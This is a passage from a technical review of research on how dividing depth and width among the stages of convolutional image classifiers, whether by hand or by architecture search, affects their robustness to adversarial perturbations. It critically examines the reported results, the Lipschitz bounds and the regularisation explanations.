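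They then showed that networks inside the range had lower errors than those outside it. This is weak confirmation, because they derived the range from the best of the same networks. Compute may again be a confounder, since a deeper and narrower network with the same number of parameters usually needs more compute.

The networks of Shihua Huang et al. provide a better check, because that group used different data, a different training method and a compute budget. By the formula, WRN-A1 has a ratio of (80/14 + 224/14)/2, or 10.9, and the three larger networks have ratios between 10.9 and 11.8. All four fall inside the range, even though the two groups derived their rules in different ways. The uniform WRN-28-10 has a ratio of 60 and WRN-34-R has 96. The agreement supports deep and narrow networks in general, but it is not evidence about the last stage.

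The ratio of 9 for the four-stage network needs correcting. With 36, 72, 140 and 270 channels, the network would have about 9 million parameters, but the paper lists 26 million. The parameter counts match if the 3×3 convolutions have twice as many channels, split into two groups, and the listed widths are those of one group. Counting all the channels, as the definition seems to require, gives a ratio of about 18, outside the recommended range of 7.5 to 13.5. The 5-8-13-1 network with ResNet-50's widths is also outside the range, at 16. The range is therefore hard to apply to blocks with grouped convolutions without knowing which widths the sampled networks used.

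### How much of the ImageNet gain comes from the stages

Peng and colleagues applied their design changes to ResNet-50 one after another, training each version three times with Fast-AT. The standard deviations of robust accuracy range from 0.10 to 0.31 pp.

| Version | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% | |
| New depth and width | 57.85% | 33.87% | 3.28 pp |
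| New stem | 58.00% | 34.90% | 1.03 pp |
| Channel attention | 60.22% | 36.43% | 1.53 pp |
| Smooth activation | 62.02% | 39.65% | 3.22 pp |

The depth and width changes account for 3.28 of the total 9.06 pp gain, a little over a third. Replacing the ReLU activation with SiLU, a smooth function, adds almost as much and doesn't involve the stages. The depth and width step also includes the grouped convolutions, so its gain reflects more than how capacity is divided among stages. In a similar sequence of changes in *RobArch*, depth alone added 2.90 of 9.45 pp.

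These shares depend on the order of the changes. The main change to the stem, which moves a downsampling step from the pooling layer into the first block of stage 1, gained 2.49 pp when Peng and colleagues applied it to plain ResNet-50. The whole stem change added only 1.03 pp when applied after the new depth and width. Their gains might overlap because the stem change and the new depth and width both add computation at high resolution. If the stem change had come first, the gain credited to depth and width would probably have been smaller.

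All these measurements use Fast-AT for training and PGD-10 for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, an attack that takes little compute had made the benefit of a narrow last stage look larger than it was. To test whether the ImageNet gains hold under AutoAttack, *RobArch* retrained three networks with multi-step adversarial training. The middle one has the new depths, grouped convolutions, stem and channel attention, but still uses ReLU.

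| Network | Fast-AT, PGD-10 | Multi-step training, PGD-10 | Multi-step training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.43% | 39.66% | 34.96% |
| Intermediate network | 36.61% | 45.67% | 41.44% |
| RobArch-S (all changes) | 39.88% | 48.19% | 44.14% |

From ResNet-50 to RobArch-S, the combined changes gained 9.5 pp with the low-compute training and test, and nearly as much, 9.2 pp, with multi-step training and AutoAttack. In larger networks, the full set of changes gained 6.5 pp over ResNet-101 and 6.9 pp over WRN-101-2 under AutoAttack.

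But every redesigned network tested with AutoAttack had a new stem and channel attention as well as new depths, and all but one had a new activation. None of the three studies reports an AutoAttack score for a network in which only the stages changed. In Fast-AT, depth accounted for 2.9 of the intermediate network's 6.2 pp gain. If depth kept that share under AutoAttack, it would account for about 3 of the 6.5 pp gain, but this is only an estimate.

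The AutoAttack results also amount to one experiment, although two papers report them. Peng and colleagues' three redesigned networks are apparently the same models as the *RobArch* networks, since they have the same depths and the same clean, PGD-100 and AutoAttack accuracies to the second decimal. Peng and colleagues also tested the design on CIFAR, with and without generated training images, but they again made all the changes together.

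Fast-AT seems to rank similar residual networks correctly, since their order in the table is the same in every column, but it is much less reliable across families. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, reached only 10.5% under PGD-10 after Fast-AT, about 20 percentage points below ResNet-50. With a training recipe suited to it, ConvNeXt-T scored 41.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50. *NERO-Net* (2026) still cites the smaller last stage as beneficial, but notes that such studies rely on adversarial training, which makes it hard to isolate the architecture's contribution.

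Training recipes have also changed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examines large ImageNet classifiers, including ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, that were trained for 300 epochs on three-step attacks with strong data augmentation. The depth rule and the WD range come from networks trained for 15 epochs on single-step attacks. The retrained *RobArch* networks can't show whether the same stage proportions would be best under a longer recipe, because no two of them differ only in their stages.

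## What have automated architecture searches found about where capacity should go?

The rules so far came from grids and samples that researchers laid out by hand. Neural architecture search (NAS) automates this work. The researcher defines a search space, which is the set of networks a program may choose from, and an objective, and the program looks for networks that score well on it. In a robustness-targeted search, the objective includes accuracy under attack or a substitute for it. The early search spaces contained only one way of dividing capacity among stages, so those searches could not compare different divisions.

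### Searching the cell inside a fixed skeleton

Most early searches looked for a cell, a small graph whose edges are operations such as convolutions, pooling steps or shortcuts. The full network is a stack of cells. Researchers set by hand the number of cells, the points where the feature map's resolution halves and the number of channels at each point.

RobNet is the best-known early example. In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained one large network containing all the candidate cells, so that the candidates could share its weights. They then sampled candidates, adversarially trained each for a few more epochs, and scored it by its accuracy under PGD on validation images.

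Other searches changed the objective or the menu of operations:

- RACL, from Dong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, chooses among eight operations and limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input.
- AdvRush, from Mok and co-authors (2021), favours cells whose loss changes smoothly around each image.
- *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) fixes three phases with 24 channels in every node. This is an unusually narrow last stage, but every candidate has it, so the search can't show whether it helps.

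Like a WideResNet, the usual search skeleton doubles the channels whenever the spatial resolution halves, so every candidate built on it has about three quarters of its parameters in the last third of the network.

Two public benchmarks cannot rank different ways of dividing capacity across stages, because all their networks share one outer structure. Both use NAS-Bench-201, a search space whose cells have four nodes and six edges, with five possible operations on each edge. That gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, attacked all 6,466 networks after ordinary training. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) adds clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training. These datasets let researchers test search methods without training thousands of networks, and Jung and co-authors used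 theirs to check whether measures based on derivatives predict robustness.

Wang and colleagues list the early searched networks at about 5G FLOPs beside two hand-designed ones, all trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | CW-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.20G | 84.62% | 53.15% | 51.66% |
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3M | 5.10G | 84.57% | 48.94% | 47.48% |
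| RACL | 32.5M | 4.93G | 83.91% | 53.22% | 51.37% |
| AdvRush | 32.6M | 4.97G | 84.95% | 53.27% | 52.90% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.11G | 85.46% | 55.72% | 54.42% |

Under AutoAttack, RobNet's network is 4.2 pp less robust than the plain WRN-28-10, RACL's is about equal to it, and AdvRush's is 1.2 pp more robust. RobustResNet-A1 is more robust than all three. In the supplement to the published *Revisiting Residual Networks* (2023), Shihua Huang et al. report that their design beats searched networks by 2.5 pp or more under CW-40. Part of that lead comes from their new block, but WRN-A1, which has the ordinary block and a smaller last stage, also beats AdvRush's network by roughly 1.5 pp under CW-40. Reshaping the stages of a plain network therefore improved robustness more than searching for a better cell within the usual stages.

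### A different cell and fewer channels in the last third

Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, started from the 2021 finding that depth and width matter differently in different stages, and guessed that the best cell might also differ by position. Their method, ARNAS, divides the network into thirds where the grid halves. The first two thirds share one searched cell, the Accurate Cell, and the last third has its own, the Robust Cell. They also changed the channel proportions from the usual 1-2-4 to 1-2-2, so the last third is no wider than the middle one.

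A 1-2-2 channel ratio corresponds to WideResNet widths of 10-10-5, since the base channel counts already double at each stage. That is close to the 10-10-4 that Hanxun Huang et al. found by hand.

The objective has two parts, the loss on clean validation images and the loss on adversarial ones. Earlier searches added the two with a fixed weight. ARNAS computes the gradient of each loss with respect to the architecture, θ for the clean loss and θ̄ for the adversarial one, and chooses the mixture with the shortest combined gradient:

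$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{0 \le \gamma \le 1} \left\| \gamma\theta + (1-\gamma)\bar{\theta} \right\|_2^2$$

A small step against this combined gradient lowers both losses, unless no direction does.

Ou and colleagues ran the search on a small network of eight cells. For the final test, they stacked 20 cells with 64, 128 and 128 channels and trained the network with SAT for 200 epochs. It had 4.5 million parameters and reached 85.92% clean accuracy, 55.87% under PGD-20 and 52.66% under AutoAttack. The next best searched network in their comparison reached 50.44% under AutoAttack. A competing network, ABanditNAS-10, reached 81.31% under the one-step FGSM attack but only 16.03% under AutoAttack, which shows that a weak test can badly mislead a search.

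They also varied the placement of the cells and the channel proportions separately. In the table, A is the Accurate Cell and R the Robust Cell, listed from input to output:

| Cells | Channels | Equivalent width | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-A-A | 1-2-4 | 10-10-10 | 83.16% | 51.82% |
| A-A-R | 1-2-4 | 10-10-10 | 82.99% | 52.36% |
| A-A-R | 1-2-3 | 10-10-7.5 | 83.04% | 53.03% |
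| A-A-R | 1-2-2 | 10-10-5 | 85.92% | 55.87% |
| A-R-A | 1-2-2 | 10-10-5 | 80.36% | 50.74% |
| R-A-A | 1-2-2 | 10-10-5 | 81.71% | 52.51% |

Giving the last third its own cell adds 0.5 pp of robust accuracy at the usual proportions, and narrowing that third to give 1-2-2 proportions adds another 3.5 pp. Most of the gain therefore comes from a change the researchers made to the skeleton by hand, not from the searched operations. They report the total gain as 2.78 pp, but their table gives 4.05. At 1-2-2, putting the Robust Cell in the first or middle third lowers robust accuracy by 3 to 5 pp. They did not test the same cell throughout (A-A-A) at 1-2-2, so the effect of narrowing the last third alone is unknown.

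Compute may again explain part of the gain. Nearly all the weights in these cells are in 1×1 convolutions, so the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the channel count. By this estimate, the last third of a 1-2-2 network has 44% of the parameters and 11% of the compute, and the network needs 1.75 times the FLOPs of a 1-2-4 network with the same number of parameters. The final networks are consistent with this estimate. The ARNAS network needs 1.27G FLOPs for 4.5 million parameters, while the AdvRush network needs 0.67G for 4.2 million.

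Ou and colleagues noticed the extra FLOPs and inferred that compute affects robustness separately from parameter count. They suggest that earlier studies disagreed about whether more parameters help because those studies ignored compute. The ablation table doesn't list FLOPs, so it can't show how much of the 3.5 pp difference would remain at equal compute.

The hand-designed 5-5-2 WideResNet of Hanxun Huang et al. is a rough point of comparison for the searched networks. It has 4.3 million parameters, needs 1.2G FLOPs and scored 54.07% under PGD-20, also after SAT. The ARNAS network is 1.8 pp better at nearly the same size, while most of the other searched networks are 1 to 2 pp worse than the WideResNet but use about half its compute. The groups used different code and training schedules, so gaps of this size are only suggestive. Still, the plain network with a narrow last stage is close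 to the best searched one.

Ou and colleagues repeated the search with four random seeds and examined the ten best networks from each run. The Accurate Cells used mostly separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own and then mix the channels. The Robust Cells used no shortcuts and mostly dilated convolutions, which spread their weights over a wider area. Ou and colleagues say the dilated operations have fewer weights than the separable ones. If so, the search further reduced the capacity of the last third, which the researchers had already narrowed.

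The result carried over to CIFAR-100, where the ARNAS network scored 29.54% under PGD-20, 3.7 pp above a network from a search for clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 images, it scored 21.49% under PGD-20, below the uniform WRN-34-12's 24.83%. Ou and colleagues emphasise its 50.00% under FGSM, but the 28-point gap between one-step and 20-step attacks is a warning sign and resembles the catastrophic overfitting seen on ImageNet. *On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar limit for networks without adversarial training. Searched networks were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and simple tasks, but less robust on larger or harder ones.

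### Shrinking a large network stage by stage

ARNAS still fixed the proportions before the search began. Wang and colleagues doubt that any fixed rule suits every attack and budget, so their method, RC-NAS, searches for the depth and width of each stage. It starts from a uniform "teacher" network (WRN-28-10, WRN-34-12, WRN-46-14 or WRN-70-16, for budgets of 5G, 10G, 20G or 40G FLOPs respectively) and shrinks it.

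A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from a reward, makes four choices for each stage:

- the fraction of the depth to keep;
- the fraction of the width to keep;
- whether the stage begins by halving the grid;
- whether it uses the residual block of Shihua Huang et al.

The agent bases these choices on the teacher's layout and FLOPs and on how strongly the attack changes the teacher's output. For a network within the compute budget, the reward is

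$$r = C(2-C)\cdot\frac{A_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where A is robust accuracy and C measures how much of the teacher the agent has removed. Networks over the budget get a penalty that grows stricter during the search. The agent first practises on about 500 networks across several datasets, attacks and teachers, which takes around 45 hours. It then adapts to one target task in ten iterations, which takes 3 to 9 hours.

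As the attack got stronger, the agent cut the last stage more and the first two stages less. This was clearest on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack with the two largest teachers. The budget also affected the agent's choices. On CIFAR-10 and especially CIFAR-100, it kept relatively more of the last stage's width when it started from WRN-28-10 than from WRN-34-12, and its 5G networks were wider for their depth than its 10G ones. Wang and colleagues reason that a small network needs width to learn the features at all, whereas a larger one can give up some width for robustness. RobustScaling, by contrast, uses nearly the same proportions from 5G to 40G.

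Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the searched networks reportedly score between 57.66% (5G) and 59.98% (40G), which is 3.2 to 3.7 pp above the RobustResNets at the same budgets, and they are slightly smaller. If these figures are right, using one fixed layout lowers robust accuracy by more than 3 pp.

### Reasons to doubt the adaptive layouts

The reward may favour a small last stage. If C counts parameters, which Wang and colleagues don't specify, halving the weights of stage 3 in a uniform WideResNet removes about 38% of the network, while halving those of stage 1 removes about 2%. The agent then gets a much larger reward for cutting stage 3, even if robustness doesn't change. This can't explain why it cut more of that stage under stronger attacks, since the reward has the same form for every attack.

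Noise might explain some of that. Each candidate trains for only five epochs, and the agent measures its accuracy on 256 images. For a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, as large as the reported advantage. Averaging over many candidates reduces this noise, but Wang and colleagues show one layout per task, so the variation between repeated searches is unknown.

The final scores also have problems. According to the published procedure, the attack creates its test images against the teacher, and the student then classifies them. This is a transfer attack, which is usually weaker than a direct one. The WideResNet scores in the comparison match those that Shihua Huang et al. got from direct attacks, so the students and the WideResNets may have been tested with different kinds of attack. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the students' scores are lower than is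 usual for transfer attacks between adversarially trained networks, which left 65% to 85% accuracy in tests by Ou and colleagues.

Other results are hard to reconcile with a correctly working attack:

- Raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowers the PGD-20 accuracy of the 5G network only from 61.05% to 60.15%. For RobustResNet-A2, accuracy rises from 59.72% at 8/255 to 60.78% at 12/255, although a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does.
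- On Tiny-ImageNet, the 20G network scores 22.79% under PGD-20 and 28.55% under AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the stronger test.
- The sizes listed for the enlarged AdvRush networks don't add up. Going from 7 to 10 repeats of a cell at the same 96 channels should add about 40% to both parameters and compute, but the listed parameters double and the compute nearly quadruples.

The flat response to the perturbation limit is especially odd because robustness normally falls as the limit rises. Cheng, Li and colleagues designed the search in *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness* because networks tuned to one small perturbation can do poorly under larger ones.

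The ratio of a network's FLOPs to its parameters doesn't depend on the attacks. It gives the average number of grid positions at which the network applies each weight, so it is higher when more of the weights are in the early stages. The ratio is about 145 for the uniform teachers, between 259 and 278 for the searched networks, and between 262 and 277 for the RobustResNets. By this coarse measure, the agent moved capacity towards the input about as far as the hand-made rule had. The stages may still differ, because different layouts can have the same ratio and the agent could also skip a halving of the grid.

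The agent's advantage over the rule also depended on its practice on other tasks. Without that practice, the 5G search on CIFAR-10 produced a network with 54.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as RobustResNet-A1 at 54.42%. The searched layouts are therefore weak evidence for abandoning a fixed rule, though they move capacity in the same general direction as the rule does.

### Evolving a network without adversarial training

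RobNet, ARNAS and RC-NAS all trained their candidates on adversarial examples. *NERO-Net* used ordinary training during its search to isolate the architecture's contribution. It also dropped the fixed skeleton, so its evolutionary algorithm could add, copy, remove and reconnect layers, choose up to 256 filters for each, and place the steps that halve the grid anywhere among as many as 30 units.

The fitness score combined clean accuracy C with accuracy A under FGSM, measured on the images the network classified correctly:

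$$F = \frac{17\,CA}{C + 16A}$$

With these constants, clean accuracy counts for more than FGSM accuracy. For the best network (C = 87.5%, A = 33.3%), ten more points of FGSM accuracy would count about as much as three or four more points of clean accuracy. The search used FGSM because stronger attacks would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, leaving too little difference between candidates to select on.

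After longer ordinary training, the evolved network had 93.47% clean accuracy and 47.88% under FGSM, but only 0.13% under PGD-20. With adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.96% over the whole test set, or 40.40% counting only the images it classified correctly before the attack. NSGA-Net, the existing architecture from which evolution started, reached about 40% on the second measure with 3.4 million parameters, against the evolved network's 26.7 million. The researchers suggest that the larger network needs its own training recipe. The evolved network did better than NSGA-Net against perturbations limited by their total size instead of by the change to each pixel.

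The search could in principle have found a network with a small last stage, but the winning network has no clear stages to compare. It has 13 computing units and seven pooling units, and some of its connections jump across the pooling steps. The researchers leave the study of its layout to future work. Even a clear layout would be weak evidence about adversarially trained networks, because the evolved network performed worse than the network the search started from when both were adversarially trained.

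### Growing channels during training

The searches so far choose a layout and then train it, whereas *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds capacity during adversarial training. It uses ResNet-18, which has four stages and eight residual blocks, and changes only the hidden width, the number of channels between a block's two convolutions. Every block starts at a quarter of its normal hidden width. Each growth step multiplies one block's hidden width by about 1.15, so ten steps on the same block restore its normal width. New channels start with zero weight on the block's output, so the network's predictions stay almost unchanged when they are added.

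At each step, GRAPE widens the block with the highest score

$$u_l = \frac{r_l}{d_l}$$

where d is the block's current hidden width and r is the effective rank of its output on adversarial images, roughly the number of independent directions that the features use. A high score suggests that a block is carrying many directions through few channels.

GRAPE also adds a stabilisation term to the loss, which smooths the loss around the current weights and gives more attention to vulnerable images. Ye and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10:

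| Version | Relative FLOPs | Relative parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Fixed ResNet-18, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Growth in fixed order, stabilised | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Guided growth, stabilised (GRAPE) | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

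The full method is 5.24 pp more robust than the fixed network at nearly equal FLOPs. Stabilisation alone provides 4.35 pp of that without changing the architecture. Growing the blocks in a fixed order, from first to last, adds 0.47 pp and ends with an ordinary ResNet-18. Only the remaining 0.42 pp can come from a different allocation, and without repeated runs a gain this small could be noise. Guided growth without stabilisation gained 1.58 pp, but it had no fixed-order control, so the gain could come from the gradual growth as well as the final layout.

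Ye and colleagues use only a bar chart to show which blocks grew, but the main change can be inferred from the totals. GRAPE has about 2.4 million (21.4%) fewer parameters than ResNet-18. Cutting every block in the first three stages to its starting width would remove only 2.0 million, so the last stage must be narrower than in ResNet-18. Total compute hardly changed, so the earlier blocks must be wider.

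The growth rule may move capacity towards the input simply because the early blocks start out narrow, whether or not this improves robustness. Effective rank can't exceed the number of images in the batch used to measure it. With a batch of 128, the last two blocks, which start at 128 hidden channels, could score at most 1, while the first two, which start at 16, could score up to 4.

A ResNet-18 with a narrower last stage had a fifth fewer parameters and lost no robustness, but this has been shown only for PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack as future work. On WideResNets trained with SAT, a similar change appeared more than twice as beneficial under PGD-20 as under AutoAttack.

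## Why would a smaller last stage help?

Grids, sampled layouts and automated searches have mostly led to fewer parameters in the last stage, but these results don't show why. Hanxun Huang et al. proposed in 2021 that wider and deeper networks react more strongly to small changes in their input, and that the last stage is where a network can shrink without losing the capacity it needs. They support this with a mathematical bound and with measurements on trained networks, though the bound is the weaker evidence.

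### The Lipschitz bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If L is small, an attacker who may change an image only slightly can change the network's output only slightly.

Computing L exactly for a deep network is impractical, so Hanxun Huang et al. bound it from above:

1. A chain of layers can stretch a change in the input by no more than the product of what each layer can do alone. The most that a weight matrix θ can stretch a vector is its largest singular value, ‖θ‖₂. The ReLU activation never stretches anything, so L is at most the product of ‖θ‖₂ over all layers.
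2. Random-matrix theory gives the typical size of that singular value. If the entries of a matrix with h₁ columns and h₂ rows are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, the expected largest singular value is at most (√h₁ + √h₂)σ.
3. Multiplying over the n layers gives

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j .$$

Each layer multiplies the bound by a factor that grows with the square root of its width, so the bound grows exponentially with depth.

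A convolution is also multiplication by a very large matrix. For a k×k filter on an m×m grid, with W₁ input channels and W₂ output channels, the same step gives the factor (m√W₁ + (m − k + 1)√W₂)σ. A shortcut adds 1 to the product for its block.

The proof models the network as only weight matrices and activations. WideResNets also have normalisation layers, which divide each channel by its typical size and can therefore amplify a change. So the formula is not strictly an upper bound for the networks in the experiments. Normalisation also undoes any rescaling of the convolution just before it, which weakens the paper's claim that weight decay helps robustness by reducing σ.

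### The bound does not single out the last stage

An ordinary 3×3 convolution in WRN-34-10 has the same number of input and output channels, so its factor is (2m − 2)√W σ. The table gives its value at the standard widening factor of 10, after reducing the stage's widening factor to 4, and with practitioners' usual σ, which the next subsection explains.

| Stage | Grid | Widening factor 10 | Widening factor 4 | Usual σ, any width |
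|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 784σ | 496σ | 29.2 |
| 2 | 16×16 | 537σ | 339σ | 14.1 |
| 3 | 8×8 | 354σ | 224σ | 6.6 |

Reducing a stage's width from 10 to 4 multiplies each of its factors in the bound by √0.4, or about 0.63. Each stage has ten such factors, one per layer, so the bound falls about a hundredfold whichever stage is narrowed. In the experiments, however, only narrowing stage 3 raised robust accuracy.

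The bound explains the effects of depth less well. Its largest factors are in stage 1, so removing a block there lowers the bound about five times as much as removing one from stage 3. But removing blocks from stage 1 made the network less robust, while removing them from stage 3 made it more robust.

The bound also gives the paper's two main networks in the wrong order. At equal σ and without the shortcuts, it is about 20 times higher for WRN-34-R than for WRN-34-12, because widening stages 1 and 2 raises it more than narrowing stage 3 lowers it. It also grows exponentially with depth, although Shihua Huang et al. found that, at fixed compute, deeper and narrower networks were more robust up to a point.

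### Standard initialisation cancels the width

The middle columns of the table hold σ fixed while the width changes. In practice, σ depends on the width. The usual scheme, He initialisation, draws the weights of a layer of width h with variance 2/h so that signals neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the network. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, the factor in the bound becomes

$$\left(\sqrt{h}+\sqrt{h}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{h}} = 2\sqrt{2},$$

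whatever the width. For a 3×3 convolution the variance is 2/(9W), and the factor is (2m − 2)√2/3, which again doesn't contain W. That is the last column of the table. Narrowing a stage then leaves the bound almost unchanged.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reach the same result from the other direction. They rewrite the 2021 bound for n fully connected layers of width h under a closely related initialisation and get

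$$2^{(3n-5)/2}\sqrt{h}.$$

Each hidden layer contributes 2√2, and the only remaining width term, √h, comes from the output layer, whose variance in this scheme doesn't depend on h. This term does depend on the last stage, because h is the number of channels that reach the classifier. But cutting 640 channels to 256 reduces it by a factor of only 1.6, and it disappears if the output layer's variance also shrinks with its input width.

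Training changes the weights, so σ in a trained network may not follow the initialisation. Hanxun Huang et al. plot the weights of three layers of an adversarially trained WRN-34-10 as evidence that the weights are normally distributed. Supporting the claim about width would require measuring σ in trained networks of several widths.

### Convolution matrices are mostly zeros and repeats

The random-matrix result requires every entry to be an independent draw, and a convolution's matrix is far from meeting this condition. In stage 1, a 3×3 filter touches 9 of the 1,024 grid positions, so more than 99% of the entries are zero, and each weight is repeated in about 900 rows. Hanxun Huang et al. mistakenly state in their appendix that a matrix filled with filter weights and zeros meets their assumption.

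A better estimate comes from assuming that the grid wraps around at its edges. A Fourier transform then splits the convolution into separate small matrices, one for each spatial frequency. Each has W₁ columns and W₂ rows, with entries of variance k²σ², so the largest singular value is roughly k(√W₁ + √W₂)σ, which doesn't depend on the grid size. The published factor is about ten times too large in stage 1 and a little over twice too large in stage 3.

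With the usual σ, the corrected factor is 2√2 for a convolution in any stage and at any width. The differences between stages in the table came from the faulty step. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect width to affect a trained network's sensitivity, though it doesn't rule out an effect.

### Measurements on trained networks

The empirical half of the argument uses two measures. One comes from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, who call an image stable if no permitted change alters the network's answer, right or wrong. Perturbation stability is the share of images that are stable. The other is the empirical Lipschitz constant, the average over N test images of

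$$\max_{x'}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty},$$

where PGD-20 searches for the x′ that gives the largest ratio. Hanxun Huang et al. plot both measures for the networks in their depth and width studies. The directions of change are:

| Change | Empirical Lipschitz constant of the whole network | Stability | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower stage 1 | no clear fall | falls | falls | falls |
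| Narrower stage 2 | falls | falls | falls | falls |
| Narrower stage 3 | falls | rises | about the same | rises |
| WRN-34-12 to WRN-34-R | falls | rises | rises | rises |

The stage 2 row matters most because narrowing stage 2 made the whole network less sensitive by this measure but did not improve its robustness. So even in the paper's own data, a lower Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a network more robust.

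In *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks*, Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab (2023) found that widening a network can raise both its Lipschitz constant and its robust accuracy. They applied the 2021 bound to a MobileNet with 0.4 million parameters, trained it with TRADES on CIFAR-10, and widened all its blocks. The empirical Lipschitz constant rose from 67 to 81, and PGD-20 accuracy rose from 39.9% to 48.0%. Widening further, to 2.3 million parameters, raised the constant to 85 and lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. In a network as small as the original, added capacity clearly helps robustness more than added sensitivity hurts it.

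The empirical Lipschitz constant is only loosely connected to robustness, partly because it depends on the scale of the output. Doubling all ten class scores doubles the constant but changes no decision. An image's robustness depends on the gap between its top two scores relative to how fast those scores can change, and the constant does not account for the gap.

Hanxun Huang et al. also measured the constant at the output of every residual block. It rises with depth within each stage, falls at the start of the next stage, and is higher in wider networks. Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself. The norm in the numerator adds up the changes in all output values, and a block of WRN-34-10 has 163,840 of them in stage 1, 81,920 in stage 2 and 40,960 in stage 3. A stage with fewer values tends to score lower even if each value is just as sensitive. The whole-network comparison avoids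 this problem because every network has ten outputs.

Perturbation stability has a different limitation, because it is part of the definition of robust accuracy. An image counts as robust if the network classifies it correctly and it is stable, meaning the attack doesn't change the network's answer. In Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10, 84.90% of images were correct, 67.25% were stable and 54.18% were both, so about 13% kept the same wrong answer throughout the attack. If clean accuracy stays the same while robust accuracy rises, more of the correctly classified images must be stable. Higher stability therefore shows that the gain from a narrower stage 3 comes from fewer answers changing under attack rather than more being correct at the start, but it doesn't explain why fewer change.

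### Is the last stage special because it is last?

Hanxun Huang et al.'s theorem didn't match their results for stages 1 and 2. They explain that the theorem considers only neighbouring layers, whereas distant layers also interact. In WRN-34-R, the wider early stages raise the empirical Lipschitz constant of their own blocks, and the narrow last stage lowers it again before the output. They conjecture that stage 3 affects the whole network more directly because it is closest to the output.

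A product of layer factors is the same in any order, so this conjecture is more a replacement for the theorem than an extension of it. It is also hard to reconcile with the ImageNet results in *RobArch*. There, the three-stage 3-4-20 network was nearly as robust as the best four-stage network, which used about the same compute and had a single block in its last stage. If depth next to the output were harmful in itself, 3-4-20 should have done much worse. But its 20-block last stage works on a 14×14 grid, and it lacks the 7×7 stage, where each block has the most parameters. This suggests that the harm comes from coarse, parameter-heavy layers, wherever they sit.

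### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

Wu and colleagues explain the cost of width through λ, the weight on the penalty in TRADES. Researchers had usually tuned λ on a small network and reused the value, often 6, for large ones. Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets with six values of λ, three times each, and tested them with PGD-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Widening factor | Clean, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust, best λ |
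|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 9 | 48.01% |
| 5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 12 | 55.61% |
| 10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 18 | 56.43% |

At λ = 6, widening improves clean accuracy but lowers stability, and the network with widening factor 10 is slightly less robust than the one with 5. When λ is tuned separately for each network, the wider one is more robust. Much of the apparent harm from width therefore came from not tuning λ for each width.

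Their theory is about as limited as the 2021 bound. They prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the input grows at most like √(hH) for a fully connected network with H layers of width h. The proof keeps the weights very close to their starting values and allows only perturbations smaller than a constant divided by H⁶(log h)³. With 34 layers, H⁶ is about 1.5 billion, so the result doesn't cover perturbations of the sizes used in practice. The measurements are better evidence. The largest input gradient along the attack was generally higher in wider networks throughout training.

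All stages widen together in these experiments, so they can't show where the instability comes from. But they raise the possibility that a narrower last stage may do better at a fixed regularisation setting simply because it needs less regularisation. Wu and colleagues also trained WRN-34-10 with a version of SAT that has an adjustable λ. Raising λ from 1, which is ordinary SAT, to 2 lifted PGD-20 accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78% and barely changed clean accuracy (85.62% to 85.41%). Narrowing the last stage under ordinary SAT also improved robust accuracy with little change in clean accuracy.

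With TRADES, the two remedies seem to affect clean accuracy differently. Raising λ from 6 to 18 lowered WRN-34-10's clean accuracy by 2.7 points, whereas WRN-34-R has higher clean accuracy than WRN-34-12 at the same λ. WRN-34-R also uses twice as much compute as WRN-34-12, which could explain its higher accuracy.

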